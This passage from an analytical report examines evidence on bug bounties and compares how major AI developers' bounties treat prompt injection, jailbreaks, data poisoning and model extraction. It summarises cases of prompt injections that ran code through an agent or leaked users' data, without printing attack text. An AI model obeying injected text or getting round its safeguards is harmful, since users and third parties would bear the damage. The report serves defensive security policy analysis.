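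Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most sensitive systems and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Most of the team worked at Google and could use its private records, which covered 957 separate flaws reported by 487 researchers. The paper also tracks two Google bounties whose rewards had stayed the same.

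| Kind of flaw | Change in flaws found per month | Elasticity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the most sensitive systems | 3.0 more | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| In reports of exceptional quality | From 1.5 to 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | From 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The last row is close to Sridhar and Ng's result, but researchers responded much more strongly where Google had raised rewards most. The ranges are wide because these flaws are rare, but the lowest plausible elasticity for the most sensitive systems is still more than ten times Sridhar and Ng's estimate for reports in general. The two bounties with unchanged rewards showed no significant increase. Total flaws rose by 37%, but Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the new rewards caused this.

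The higher rewards did not bring in more newcomers either, but they did attract a few very productive ones, and researchers who already worked on Google's products turned to more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who hunt flaws for a living from people who come across one while using a product. Someone who stumbles on a flaw will report it for a modest sum, but a professional compares rewards before deciding where to spend several weeks.

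This fits Moussouris's point that the few people who can find the most serious flaws usually have better-paid options. However, some of the productive newcomers may have left other companies' bounties. If so, part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies' users.

### Public and private programs

AI developers run their most sensitive tests by invitation, so it helps to know what a company gives up by closing its program to the public. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) examines more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021. More than 90% of the programs were private.

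Private programs received better reports than public ones. The odds that a submission described a valid, previously unreported flaw were 1.8 times higher, while the odds of a duplicate were 25% lower and the odds of a rejection 33% lower. This is mostly unsurprising, because companies invite researchers with good records to private programs. The average researcher joining a private program had already found 97 unique flaws on the platform, compared with 11 for those joining a public one.

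But private programs attract fewer new researchers and turn up fewer unique flaws as they age. Zrahia and colleagues compared how results changed at 86 private programs that opened to the public with how they changed at programs that stayed private. Opening brought in about 23 more submissions a week and ten more new researchers. Companies also learned of about six more unique flaws a week, along with seven more duplicates. The surge began to fade after three or four weeks, though the programs still did better than before opening.

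The companies chose when to open their programs to the public, so some of the improvement may have come from other things they did at the same time, such as launching a product or advertising the program. Zrahia and colleagues eased this concern by finding no significant difference in earlier trends between the programs that opened and those that stayed private. They suggest that companies start with a private program and open it once activity declines.

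An AI developer may have good reason not to open a test of its safeguards against biological weapons to the public. It can still invite new people to take part, and an outsider could reasonably ask how often it does.

### Whether finding flaws leaves fewer for attackers

A company can pay for reports of hundreds of flaws without making its product much harder to attack. Suppose a product has 1,000 serious flaws, all equally easy to find. If researchers find 40 and the company fixes them, 960 remain for attackers to find. If the product had only 50, fixing 40 would remove four-fifths of them. The company doesn't know which situation it is in because it can't count undiscovered flaws.

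In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that if fixing flaws used up the supply, people should find fewer of them in a given version of a product over time. He looked for this decline in public vulnerability records and could not rule out that the rate of discovery had stayed constant. He therefore saw little evidence that finding and fixing flaws was making software better.

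Fixing a flaw can also create risk. Attackers can study an update to learn what it repairs, then use the flaw against people who haven't installed it. If attackers would never have found the flaw by themselves, reporting it could leave those people worse off. This problem is worse for AI models that people download and run themselves, because the developer can't make them switch to a safer version. The company behind a service like ChatGPT can repair its own servers and protect every user at once.

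Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. For each flaw reported over seven and a half years, they identified the version that had introduced it, which let them separate flaws in the original code from those added later. About 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start, and people reported these old flaws less often over time. Depletion should produce this decline, but it was slow, as the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

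OpenBSD is a favourable case because its developers search their own code carefully and had left most of the original code unchanged. Each new AI model or product can add flaws while researchers are still finding the old ones, so the total number of flaws may not fall even if finding and fixing them leaves fewer in the existing code, as Ozment and Schechter found.

The number of reports to a single bounty is a poor guide to how many flaws remain. Sridhar and Ng found that programs at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than programs at the 25th percentile, after allowing for other differences. Walshe and Simpson looked at six programs and found a fairly constant rate of reports after an initial burst. A decline could mean that few flaws are left, or that researchers have lost interest.

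Zrahia and colleagues' results suggest that loss of interest among researchers explains a good part of the fall in reports. When private programs opened up, newcomers quickly found flaws that the invited researchers had missed or never looked for. Those flaws had been in the products while reports were falling. Few reports from a long-running private program are therefore not good evidence that an AI developer's product is safe.

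### How often attackers would have found the same flaw

Even if the supply of flaws is very large, a report can prevent harm if an attacker was about to find that particular flaw. This is why researchers try to measure rediscovery, or how often people searching independently find the same flaw. A high rate also suggests that the supply of findable flaws is small.

Nobody can watch attackers search for flaws, so each estimate relies on indirect evidence. Ozment counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins that more than one person had found. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation checked how often outsiders had independently found the flaws behind more than 200 secret exploits. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, many of them in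 browsers and phones.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), by Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, is the largest of these studies. It covers 25,358 valid reports about Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox.

| Study | Who made the second discovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Someone else who reported the flaw to Microsoft | 7.7% |
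| Ablon and Bogart | Anyone outside the group that held the exploit | 5.7% a year |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Another person who reported the flaw | 15–20% within a year |
| Atefi and colleagues | Another person who reported the flaw | 4–12%, depending on the browser and type of release |

These differences have plausible explanations. Ablon and Bogart's rate should be low because a group that keeps exploits secret has probably chosen flaws that are hard to find. Browsers attract many researchers who are paid to report flaws, which should push the other rates up. Atefi and colleagues' figures also miss possible later discoveries, because people rarely report a flaw that the company has already fixed. If the first researcher had stayed silent, the flaw would have stayed open longer, giving others more time to find it.

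Atefi and colleagues also found signs that developers and testers remove many easy flaws before software reaches ordinary users. In Chromium, 1,297 outside researchers reported flaws in the stable releases that ordinary people use, and only 198 did so in the development releases that come before them. Flaws also stayed open for an average of 81 days in stable releases, compared with 12 in development releases. The extra researchers and time should have made rediscovery far more common in stable releases, but the rate was only about twice as high (8.6% against 4.3%).

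Rediscoveries also tended to come soon after the first report and then became rare. This suggests that software has a limited number of flaws that many people can find, and others that may stay hidden for years. Rescorla's argument is stronger for the hidden flaws. A bounty that quickly removes the easy-to-find flaws could still do a lot of good, because less skilled attackers depend on them.

### What a report is worth

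Atefi and colleagues argue that the value of a report depends on the chance that an attacker would have exploited the flaw before somebody else reported it. If the company's own staff would have found the flaw first, the company paid for information it would soon have had anyway.

For a set of reports, the basic calculation is:

openings closed early = flaws reported × chance that an attacker would have found each one before an internal fix.

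Suppose outsiders report 40 flaws, and attackers would have found 10% of them before the company's staff fixed them. The bounty then lets the company fix about four flaws before attackers find them. The other 36 reports may still teach engineers something, but they don't directly stop an attack. At Walshe and Simpson's average of $540 a report, the company would pay about $21,600 in rewards for all 40, or $5,400 for each of the four flaws attackers would have found. That is very cheap if one of the four would have let an attacker steal millions of people's conversations, but expensive if all four were trivial.

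The 10% is the weakest part of the calculation. Atefi and colleagues use other researchers as a stand-in for attackers, but attackers may have different skills and targets. They could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited, or about one in every 580 and one in every 270 distinct flaws. If attackers would have used only one flaw in 580, 40 reports would have less than a one-in-ten chance of preventing an attack. But one in 580 is too low, because some attacks go unnoticed and companies fixed many of the other flaws before attackers could find them. The true value probably lies between one in 580 and 10%, which is a very wide range.

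A bounty can raise the odds by steering researchers towards the flaws attackers want. In Chromium, 71% of exploited flaws were high-severity, compared with 45% of outside reports. In Firefox, 63% of exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outside reports. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often, XPConnect, seldom appeared in outside reports. The most commonly exploited type of error, reading or writing outside the intended area of memory, was also common in outside reports. There were only 55 exploited flaws in total, so the details could easily be due to chance.

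There is better evidence that outsiders find different flaws from staff. Outsiders supplied 48% of valid reports for Chromium and 30% for Firefox, and their reports differed significantly from internal ones in severity, type of error and the part of the browser affected. In Chromium, for example, staff most often reported the same memory errors that attackers favoured, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had finished with it. This supports the safety view's claim that a crowd adds something to an internal team, though staff might have found some of those flaws later.

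The calculation also leaves out a bounty's effect on would-be attackers. In the model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, some hackers who would otherwise attack a company choose to report flaws to it for money. A bounty could then prevent an attack even if nobody else would ever have found the flaw. How often this happens is unclear, because people who were considering a crime have little reason to say so.

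### Whether a bounty encourages earlier release

Companies may also respond to a bounty by testing less. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models this choice with game theory. In the model, a company decides when to release its software and how much to pay for flaws. More testing leaves fewer flaws but delays revenue. After release, ethical researchers and attackers decide how hard to search, and only the first to find a severe flaw gains from it.

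The company's expected cost from a severe flaw is:

cost = K × [A × L + (1 − A) × p].

Here K is the chance that the flaw remains at release, A is the chance that an attacker finds it before a researcher does, L is the company's loss from an attack, and p is the bounty. A larger bounty makes researchers search harder, which lowers A, so the company swaps some of its risk of a large loss for a smaller payment. In the model, the best bounty rises with the damage an attack would do and with the money an attacker could make. It falls when researchers gain more reputation from a discovery, because they will accept less cash.

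In a hypothetical case, two expert researchers and two attackers are looking for a severe flaw that has a 50% chance of remaining at release. An attack would cost the company 28 units and earn the attacker 10, while a researcher would gain 2 units' worth of reputation. If searching is equally costly for both sides (with the model's cost parameter set at 2), the company's best bounty is 6 units.

| | No bounty | Bounty of 6 |
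|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw first, if it exists | 67% | 54% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 33% | 27% |
| Company's expected cost, including the bounty | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Value to the company of cutting K by one percentage point | 0.23 | 0.19 |

If the release date stays the same, both the company and its users are better off. But the bounty also makes further testing worth about a fifth less to the company, as the last row shows, while each week of delay costs as much as before. The company therefore releases earlier, with a higher chance that the flaw is still there. If K rose from 50% to about 61% and the bounty stayed at 6, the chance of an attack would return to 33%, and the earlier launch would have cancelled the whole safety gain.

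The model does not imply that companies will go that far, and in many cases users would keep some of the benefit. Gal-Or and colleagues cite work by Jiang and others in which testing after release leads a company to launch earlier, with more bugs, but results in fewer failures over the product's lifetime. The outcome depends on how quickly researchers find the extra flaws and how quickly the company repairs them.

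Gal-Or and colleagues have also become more cautious. In the 2024 version, they wrote without qualification that companies with bounties will release software sooner and with more potential flaws. In the version published in 2026, they call this a conditional result within the model and say its practical relevance depends on whether a company can check reports and deploy fixes safely. They also advise companies to treat a bounty as an addition to internal testing. Their argument describes a real temptation, especially for AI developers racing to release models before their competitors, but it is not evidence that bounties have brought any release forward.

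Some evidence suggests that bounties change what insiders do. Zhou and Hui's *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions* (2022) examined the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in widely used open-source software. After it began, in-house contributors reported fewer bugs. According to Gal-Or and colleagues' summary of the study, insiders' other contributions also declined, possibly because they faced more competition and had fewer chances to apply lessons from one task to another. If outside reports partly replace inside work, the number of flaws found through the bounty will overstate what the bounty adds.

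### Breaches and share prices

The most direct test of a bounty is whether companies suffer fewer breaches after opening one. *Does the Outsider Help?* reports that adopting a bounty increased data breaches, except at highly risk-averse companies, where it reduced them. The paper notes that bounties can attract malicious hackers as well as helpful ones, so a program might draw attention to a company that isn't ready to defend itself.

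That explanation is possible, and it fits Moussouris's account of start-ups that open a bounty before they can fix what it finds. But this result doesn't show that bounties cause breaches, because companies choose whether and when to open one, and their reasons also affect how often attackers break in.

A company may open a bounty because it has just had a breach or expects one. Sridhar and Ng relied on a similar pattern when they used recent breaches across the United States to predict how many companies would join HackerOne. Companies that feel exposed would then make up a large share of those with bounties, and bounties would look harmful even if they worked. But a company that joins after an unusually bad year would make bounties look better than they are, because its next year would probably have been better anyway.

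Companies often make other security improvements around the time they open a bounty. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), a study of how companies hire after data breaches, finds that public scrutiny pushes them towards substantive security investments and away from symbolic ones. If a company responds to bad publicity by hiring a capable security team and opening a bounty in the same month, no one can tell from a later fall in breaches which of the two helped. The difference between risk-averse companies and the rest could also come from other precautions, since cautious companies probably take many.

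Breach counts are also an imprecise measure. Many breaches begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee, which most bounties don't cover. The public learns only about breaches that a company detects and discloses. A company that starts paying more attention to security may detect more breaches, so its recorded total could rise even as it becomes safer.

A stronger study would not let companies choose when to start a bounty. A platform with a waiting list could pick at random which applicants start first, or a large company could open bounties on some of its products and wait a year before opening them on similar ones. Researchers could then compare how many flaws attackers exploited in each group. Serious attacks are rare, so the groups would have to be large. No study described here used such a design, and a handful of AI developers would be too few for one.

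Share prices offer a quicker measure, because investors respond to news within days. The first economists to study how investors react to software flaws found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average after someone publicly reported a vulnerability in its products. Such losses give companies a reason to prevent flaws, but also to keep reports quiet.

There seems to be no comparable study of how share prices change when companies open bounties. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, since investors might expect a bounty to reduce attacks or only to impress customers.

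## Which flaws AI developers pay for and which they exclude

Almost all the evidence from ordinary software concerns flaws in code, which companies generally agree they should fix. AI developers must also decide whether to pay for reports of bad behaviour by a model, and most exclude much of it. Few researchers will spend weeks looking for a flaw that earns nothing, so these exclusions limit what a bounty can find.

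### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) carried out the widest survey of these rules in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner, covering model providers, coding assistants, data science platforms and other businesses that build substantial AI products. They found 168 policies by searching bounty platforms, company websites and security.txt files, which list a website's contact details for security reports. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 passages about AI and largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and one of them labelled the rest.

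Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, not even an email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid vulnerability disclosure policy, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

Only 8% of model providers, the companies that matter most for AI safety, had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. About half of the model providers mentioned AI flaws. A company that doesn't mention them may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent.

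For each kind of flaw, Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies that mention it accept it.

| Kind of flaw | What it means | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Reaching data that belongs to someone else | 9 of 9 |
| Authorisation | Doing something the account has no permission to do | 8 of 8 |
| Model extraction | Copying a model or its inner workings | 9 of 10 |
| Data poisoning | Tampering with the data a model learns from | 6 of 7 |
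| Prompt injection | Planting text that a model obeys | 10 of 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | Getting offensive, dangerous or misleading answers | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreak | Getting around a model's safeguards | 3 of 11 |
| Hallucination | Getting a confident answer that is false | 1 of 7 |

The numbers are small, with only 11 mentions of jailbreaks across all the policies, so the last few rows describe how a handful of companies word their rules. Still, the order makes sense if companies protect their customers and their property first. The first two flaws usually harm other customers, and model extraction harms the developer, whose models contain sensitive intellectual property, as Google notes in its rules. A jailbreak may endanger people who have never used the product. Commercial self-interest is enough to explain this order, even if companies have no wish to look good, but it would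 still leave the public poorly protected.

Vendors have been widening their rules on AI flaws. Piao and colleagues used archived pages to trace 205 changes to the AI rules of 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest came in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI product. But changes to what vendors accept outnumbered changes to what they exclude by two to one, and 13 companies added AI flaws to their scope in 2024 alone.

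### Public incidents and reportable flaws

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. They linked 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 to vendors in their sample. Problems with model outputs accounted for 41% of these incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems.

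The comparison exaggerates the mismatch. The 5% appears to be a share of all 264 vendors, including those with no policy and those that have never mentioned AI. The database also relies on press reports and public submissions, and a chatbot inventing a scandal about a politician is more likely to make the news than a data leak that a company quietly fixes. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

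A bounty also wouldn't be a good way to deal with many of these incidents. Anyone can get a false answer from a chatbot in a few minutes, and the developer already knows that it happens. The developer lacks a measure of how often it happens and to whom, and rewarding the first report doesn't provide one. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for safety problems, monitoring of trends, and enough data sharing for outsiders to study the harm, but they don't ask vendors to pay for reports of these incidents.

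A stronger criticism would focus on model behaviour that is rare, dangerous and hard to discover, because a reward could help people find it. Whether developers pay for such findings depends on their specific rules.

### The rules at seven large developers

OpenAI has two public bounties, one for security flaws and one for abuse. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that the security bounty covers core products such as ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex and the API Platform, through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers abuse of the same products, including ways around OpenAI's protections against it. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI particularly wants reports about agents that act for a user, such as its Atlas browser.

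In October 2025, Google replaced its earlier arrangements with a dedicated AI bounty, which SecurityWeek describes in *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of its assistant. Meta includes its language models in its company-wide program. xAI, the developer of Grok, tells researchers in its security.txt file where to send each kind of report. For Amazon, the table relies on Piao and colleagues' quotations from the company's 2025 policy.

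| Program and date of rules | Pays for | Leaves out | Where those reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security (exclusions 2025, products November 2026) | Security flaws in ChatGPT, Codex, the API Platform and other products | Model safety issues, including jailbreaks | A separate form |
| OpenAI safety (March 2026) | Prompt injections that work at least 50% of the time, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks and other ways around content rules, with case-by-case exceptions | Private programs for certain dangers |
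| Anthropic public bounty (May 2026) | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A separate email address, with no promise of payment |
| Google AI bounty (October 2025) | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal model parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, prompt injections in themselves | Reporting tools inside each product |
| Microsoft Copilot (April 2026) | Security flaws, including prompt injections that harm other users | Harmful content, leaks of the system prompt, attacks that affect only the attacker | Its researcher portal, under "AI derived harm" |
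| Meta (April 2026) | Privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as extraction of training data | Other model behaviour | Other feedback channels |
| xAI (February 2026) | Security flaws in its products | Prompt injections and jailbreaks | A safety email address |
| Amazon (2025) | AI flaws with a security impact, such as model theft | Hallucinations and other issues with no clear security impact | No separate AI program |

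Developers differ most in how they treat prompt injection. OpenAI and Microsoft pay for it under certain conditions, while xAI directs reports of it to the same address as jailbreaks, although the victim of a prompt injection is normally the user. Google excludes prompt injections but pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data, even though prompt injection is an obvious way to do either. Its 2023 criteria accepted prompt injections that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account, and Google probably still cares more about the result than the technique.

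Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without that user clicking on anything, and as important if a click is necessary. It also lists harmful content that it will investigate, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that goes beyond what is readily available to the public. But it gives content problems no severity rating, and the Copilot bounty pays only for flaws rated moderate or higher. A researcher who reported getting that kind of help from Copilot could therefore expect an investigation but normally no reward.

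When an AI product runs on another company's model, a flaw can fall outside both companies' bounties. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose public bounties exclude jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak in Copilot that comes from the underlying OpenAI model can report it to both companies, but neither has a standing offer to pay for it. Many smaller AI products also run on another company's model. Piao and colleagues want the makers of these products either to pass reports on or to tell researchers which model they use.

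Anthropic also excludes some conventional security problems, including denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable, and attacks involving a company insider. It lists account takeovers as excluded too, although Meta counts these among the flaws it rewards most highly. Anthropic probably wants to stop people from attacking real users, since the same line mentions guessing passwords for other people's accounts, but a researcher could easily read it as excluding any flaw that allows a takeover.

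Anthropic and OpenAI also treat new features differently. Anthropic classes flaws in a research preview or beta feature as "non-core" for the first month after release. OpenAI offers special bonuses to researchers who test newly launched features, which is closer to the advice from Maillart and colleagues to direct researchers towards major updates. Anthropic may expect its staff to find the obvious mistakes in an unfinished product within a few weeks.

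All these developers pay for flaws that let an attacker reach another customer's data. None of the six besides Amazon makes a standing public offer for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a weapon, although OpenAI allows exceptions. Such a jailbreak could in principle do far more damage than a leaked conversation, so it matters a lot whether the developers have good reasons for excluding it.

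### Flaws that cannot be patched one at a time

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

The last of these reasons is the rarest, but some of the largest developers give it. OpenAI used it to exclude model behaviour from its first bounty, and Google has said that it may be infeasible to prevent jailbreaks completely. The reason is technically sound, because a model trained to refuse one jailbreak may still comply with a reworded version, and a company that paid for every rewording would waste its money.

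But a developer could deal with this by applying Anthropic's rule of one payment per underlying cause to jailbreaks, paying for the first report of a new method and nothing for its variations. Its staff would sometimes find it hard to decide what counts as a new method, but they make similar judgments about duplicate reports of bugs in code.

OpenAI's conduct also weakens the argument. In its 2023 notice, quoted by TechTarget, it asked people to report model safety issues through a form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. The reports were evidently useful, but OpenAI chose not to pay for them. It now pays for reports of prompt injections, even though nobody has a complete fix for those either.

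Mozilla's 0DIN bounty pays outsiders for flaws in other companies' models. It accepts jailbreaks and gives them a starting severity between low and high. To keep the number manageable, it excludes narrow categories for particular models. In June 2026, for example, it did not accept jailbreaks about illegal drugs for Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and for IBM's Granite it also ruled out copyright violations. 0DIN shows that a bounty can sort and price jailbreaks, but not that paying for them makes models safer, because it can't repair other companies' models.

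OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if the report shows a direct path to user harm and includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher could meet that condition by showing that an agent should ask permission before it sends an email. It would be much harder to meet for a jailbreak, because outsiders can't see the training data or the filters and can't test a repair. The exception probably helps people who find mistakes in product design.

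### Harm in the user's own session

Google's 2023 criteria excluded jailbreaks and false answers that users produce in their own sessions. Microsoft similarly does not pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. When vendors require demonstrable impact, they often mean roughly that a flaw must affect someone other than the attacker.

This rule comes naturally to people who secure websites, because a user who can break into only their own account gains nothing they didn't already have. It also works well for much of model behaviour. Someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing at them harms nobody. Extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, usually harms nobody either, and Microsoft says it does not consider this a vulnerability.

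The rule fails when the model can give a user information or help that other people have good reason to withhold. If a user gets practical help with a biological weapon, everything happens in that user's own session and the victims are strangers. No one has broken into an account or leaked customer data, so a test for harm to other users of the product will miss it.

Google's second exclusion deals with part of this problem. The company did not pay for answers already available online, or for harmful uses of a model that were already possible with other tools. This is sensible, because a jailbreak adds little danger if a search engine gives the same answer. But the own-session rule appears to also exclude cases where the model does add danger.

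One of Google's examples is also outdated. Google said that public scanning tools could already find flaws in open-source software. OpenAI's engineers now use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, according to Pogorelec. An attacker who gets past the safeguards on such a model may gain much more than a 2023 scanner offered.

Developers know how to write a better test for which flaws to pay for. Microsoft's "malicious uses" category covers content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to cause harm, especially when the information isn't widely available. This definition describes the dangerous cases fairly well and leaves out the trivial ones. Microsoft uses it to decide what to investigate, and could also use it to decide what to pay for.

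The own-session rule also assumes that the user is the attacker. But a user in distress who receives encouragement to hurt themselves is the victim, even though no other user is involved. Microsoft lists self-harm among the content problems it investigates. Systematic testing may suit these failures better than a bounty, since what matters is how often they occur in ordinary conversations.

A better argument for keeping weapons jailbreaks out of public bounties, though not one the developers rely on in these rules, is that a public reward would invite thousands of strangers to try to extract dangerous information. Any attacker caught doing so could claim to be a researcher, and the developer would find it harder to spot real misuse among the attempts. This argument supports choosing the participants, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their invitation-only programs, but not excluding such jailbreaks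 from paid testing altogether.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

Meta is one of the five vendors that exclude problems because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". OpenAI applies the same idea more precisely to prompt injections by setting a 50% threshold for reproducibility.

Triage is much easier with a threshold like that. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is:

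1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table shows how many attempts, by this formula, staff would need for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work. The last column is based on a scenario in which an attacker plants the text on a web page that 10,000 users' agents read once each.

| Success rate | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work | Expected number of hijacked agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
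| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |

A small company with one person reading reports can reasonably exclude attacks that rarely work. An attack that works half the time takes a few minutes to confirm, but one that works 1% of the time takes hundreds of attempts. A program that accepted these rarer attacks would also receive many flukes from people who tried something a thousand times and sent in the one success.

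An attack's success rate is a poor guide to its danger, however. An attack that works 10% of the time falls far below OpenAI's threshold but would still hijack 1,000 agents in this example. Attackers don't need reliability if they can reach many people cheaply. Reliability matters even less for a jailbreak, because the attacker can try again. At a 10% success rate, seven attempts give a better than even chance of success.

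A large developer can also automate the checking by running the same input hundreds of times on its own model, though this gets expensive when each attempt requires an agent to complete a long task in a browser. It could ask researchers to state how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, then pay less for attacks with lower success rates. OpenAI's single cut-off is simpler, but it gives a researcher who has found an attack that works 40% of the time a reason to keep working on it until it passes 50%. OpenAI's users would be better off if the researcher reported the attack at once.

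### Risks that come with the product

Google pays for reports of abuse risks, even though its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe them as "often inherent to product features". The rules contrast these risks with security flaws, which need a fix. Google concludes that it often shouldn't disable a feature that carries an abuse risk, and that the feature needs protections against exploitation at scale. Piao and colleagues took their title from these rules and treat the phrase as an example of how vendors justify excluding harmful content, but in the rules it helps introduce a program that rewards reports of such risks.

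Seven vendors exclude some issues because they consider them normal behavior for a language model. Skyscanner, a travel search company, calls them "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This reasoning holds for some reports. A model that writes good business letters can also write a convincing fraudulent one, so a researcher who demonstrates this has told the developer nothing new.

Its weakness is that the developer decides what the product is meant to do. Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic says the user who turned the mode on is responsible for this and does not treat it as a vulnerability. Users do choose the mode, and many programmers would find the tool tiresome without it. But a researcher who thought most users misunderstood the risk would not be paid for showing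 it, even though that evidence could lead to a safer design.

The argument is weakest where a developer has promised a protection. If a company tells the public that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, a method that gets around the refusal shows that the product doesn't do what the company said it would, even though the underlying knowledge is inherent in a model trained on much of the scientific literature.

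Developers also exclude some flaws because they are already working on them. Microsoft's Copilot rules leave out any category of flaw for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Similarly, Anthropic warns that it will probably close reports about Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates. This saves everyone time if the broader fix arrives soon. But neither company gives a date in its rules, and an outsider can't tell whether work on a fix is active or has stalled.

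### Flaws that developers handle outside their bounties

A developer that excludes a flaw from its bounty may still be working hard on it. Piao and colleagues read public policies and could not observe internal testing, red teaming or private bounties. OpenAI, for example, excludes universal jailbreaks for questions about biological weapons from its public safety bounty but pays for them in an application-only program.

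Unpaid channels can also bring in many reports, as Microsoft's did before it offered bounties. Chatbot users who come across a bad answer will often report it if there is a button to press. Without payment, developers probably miss out most on reports of flaws that take weeks of skilled work to find. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a jailbreak to write to an address that begins "modelbugbounty", but its public rules offer no reward for these reports. A user who stumbles on a jailbreak may still report it, but this arrangement gives professionals little reason to look for one.

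The public also learns less about flaws handled this way. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content rules out of the records it publishes to the CVE list, and directs people to report them through dedicated channels instead. So outsiders can't use those records to check how many such reports OpenAI has received or what it did about them.

A reporting channel does not guarantee a fix either. In December 2024, *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, by the programmer Simon Willison, relayed the account of a researcher who had reported several prompt injection problems to xAI, including ways to leak users' information. The researcher spent weeks answering the company's questions about how the attacks worked and how serious they were. xAI then closed every report as "Informational", and the researcher published the findings.

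## Advertised maximum rewards and the sums actually paid

When a report falls within the rules, the developer decides how much to pay for it. Developers advertise the largest reward a researcher could win, and news stories put that number in the headline, but a typical report earns far less. The signalling view predicts that developers will advertise large maximum rewards and pay small sums. OpenAI's bounty largely fit that prediction until late 2026. Google's fits it less well, because researchers have won some of its largest rewards.

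### OpenAI's maximum and its average

OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Bugcrowd, which hosts the program, displays the number of rewarded flaws and the average payment. Pringle found an average of $1,287.50 there the day after launch. Techopedia's *Can Bug Bounties Fix GenAI's Security Problems?* gave $503.76 in August 2024, and Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gave $590.95 in late March 2026. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI raised its maximum reward to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". It had rewarded 209 submissions by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

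| Date | Maximum reward | Flaws rewarded since launch | Reported average | Maximum ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $20,000 | 14 | $1,287.50 | 16 |
| August 2024 | $20,000 | 112 | $503.76 | 40 |
| March 2025 | $100,000 | 209 | Not reported | – |
| March 2026 | $100,000 | 417 | $590.95 | 169 |
| November 2026 | $172,000 with bonuses | Not reported | Not reported | – |

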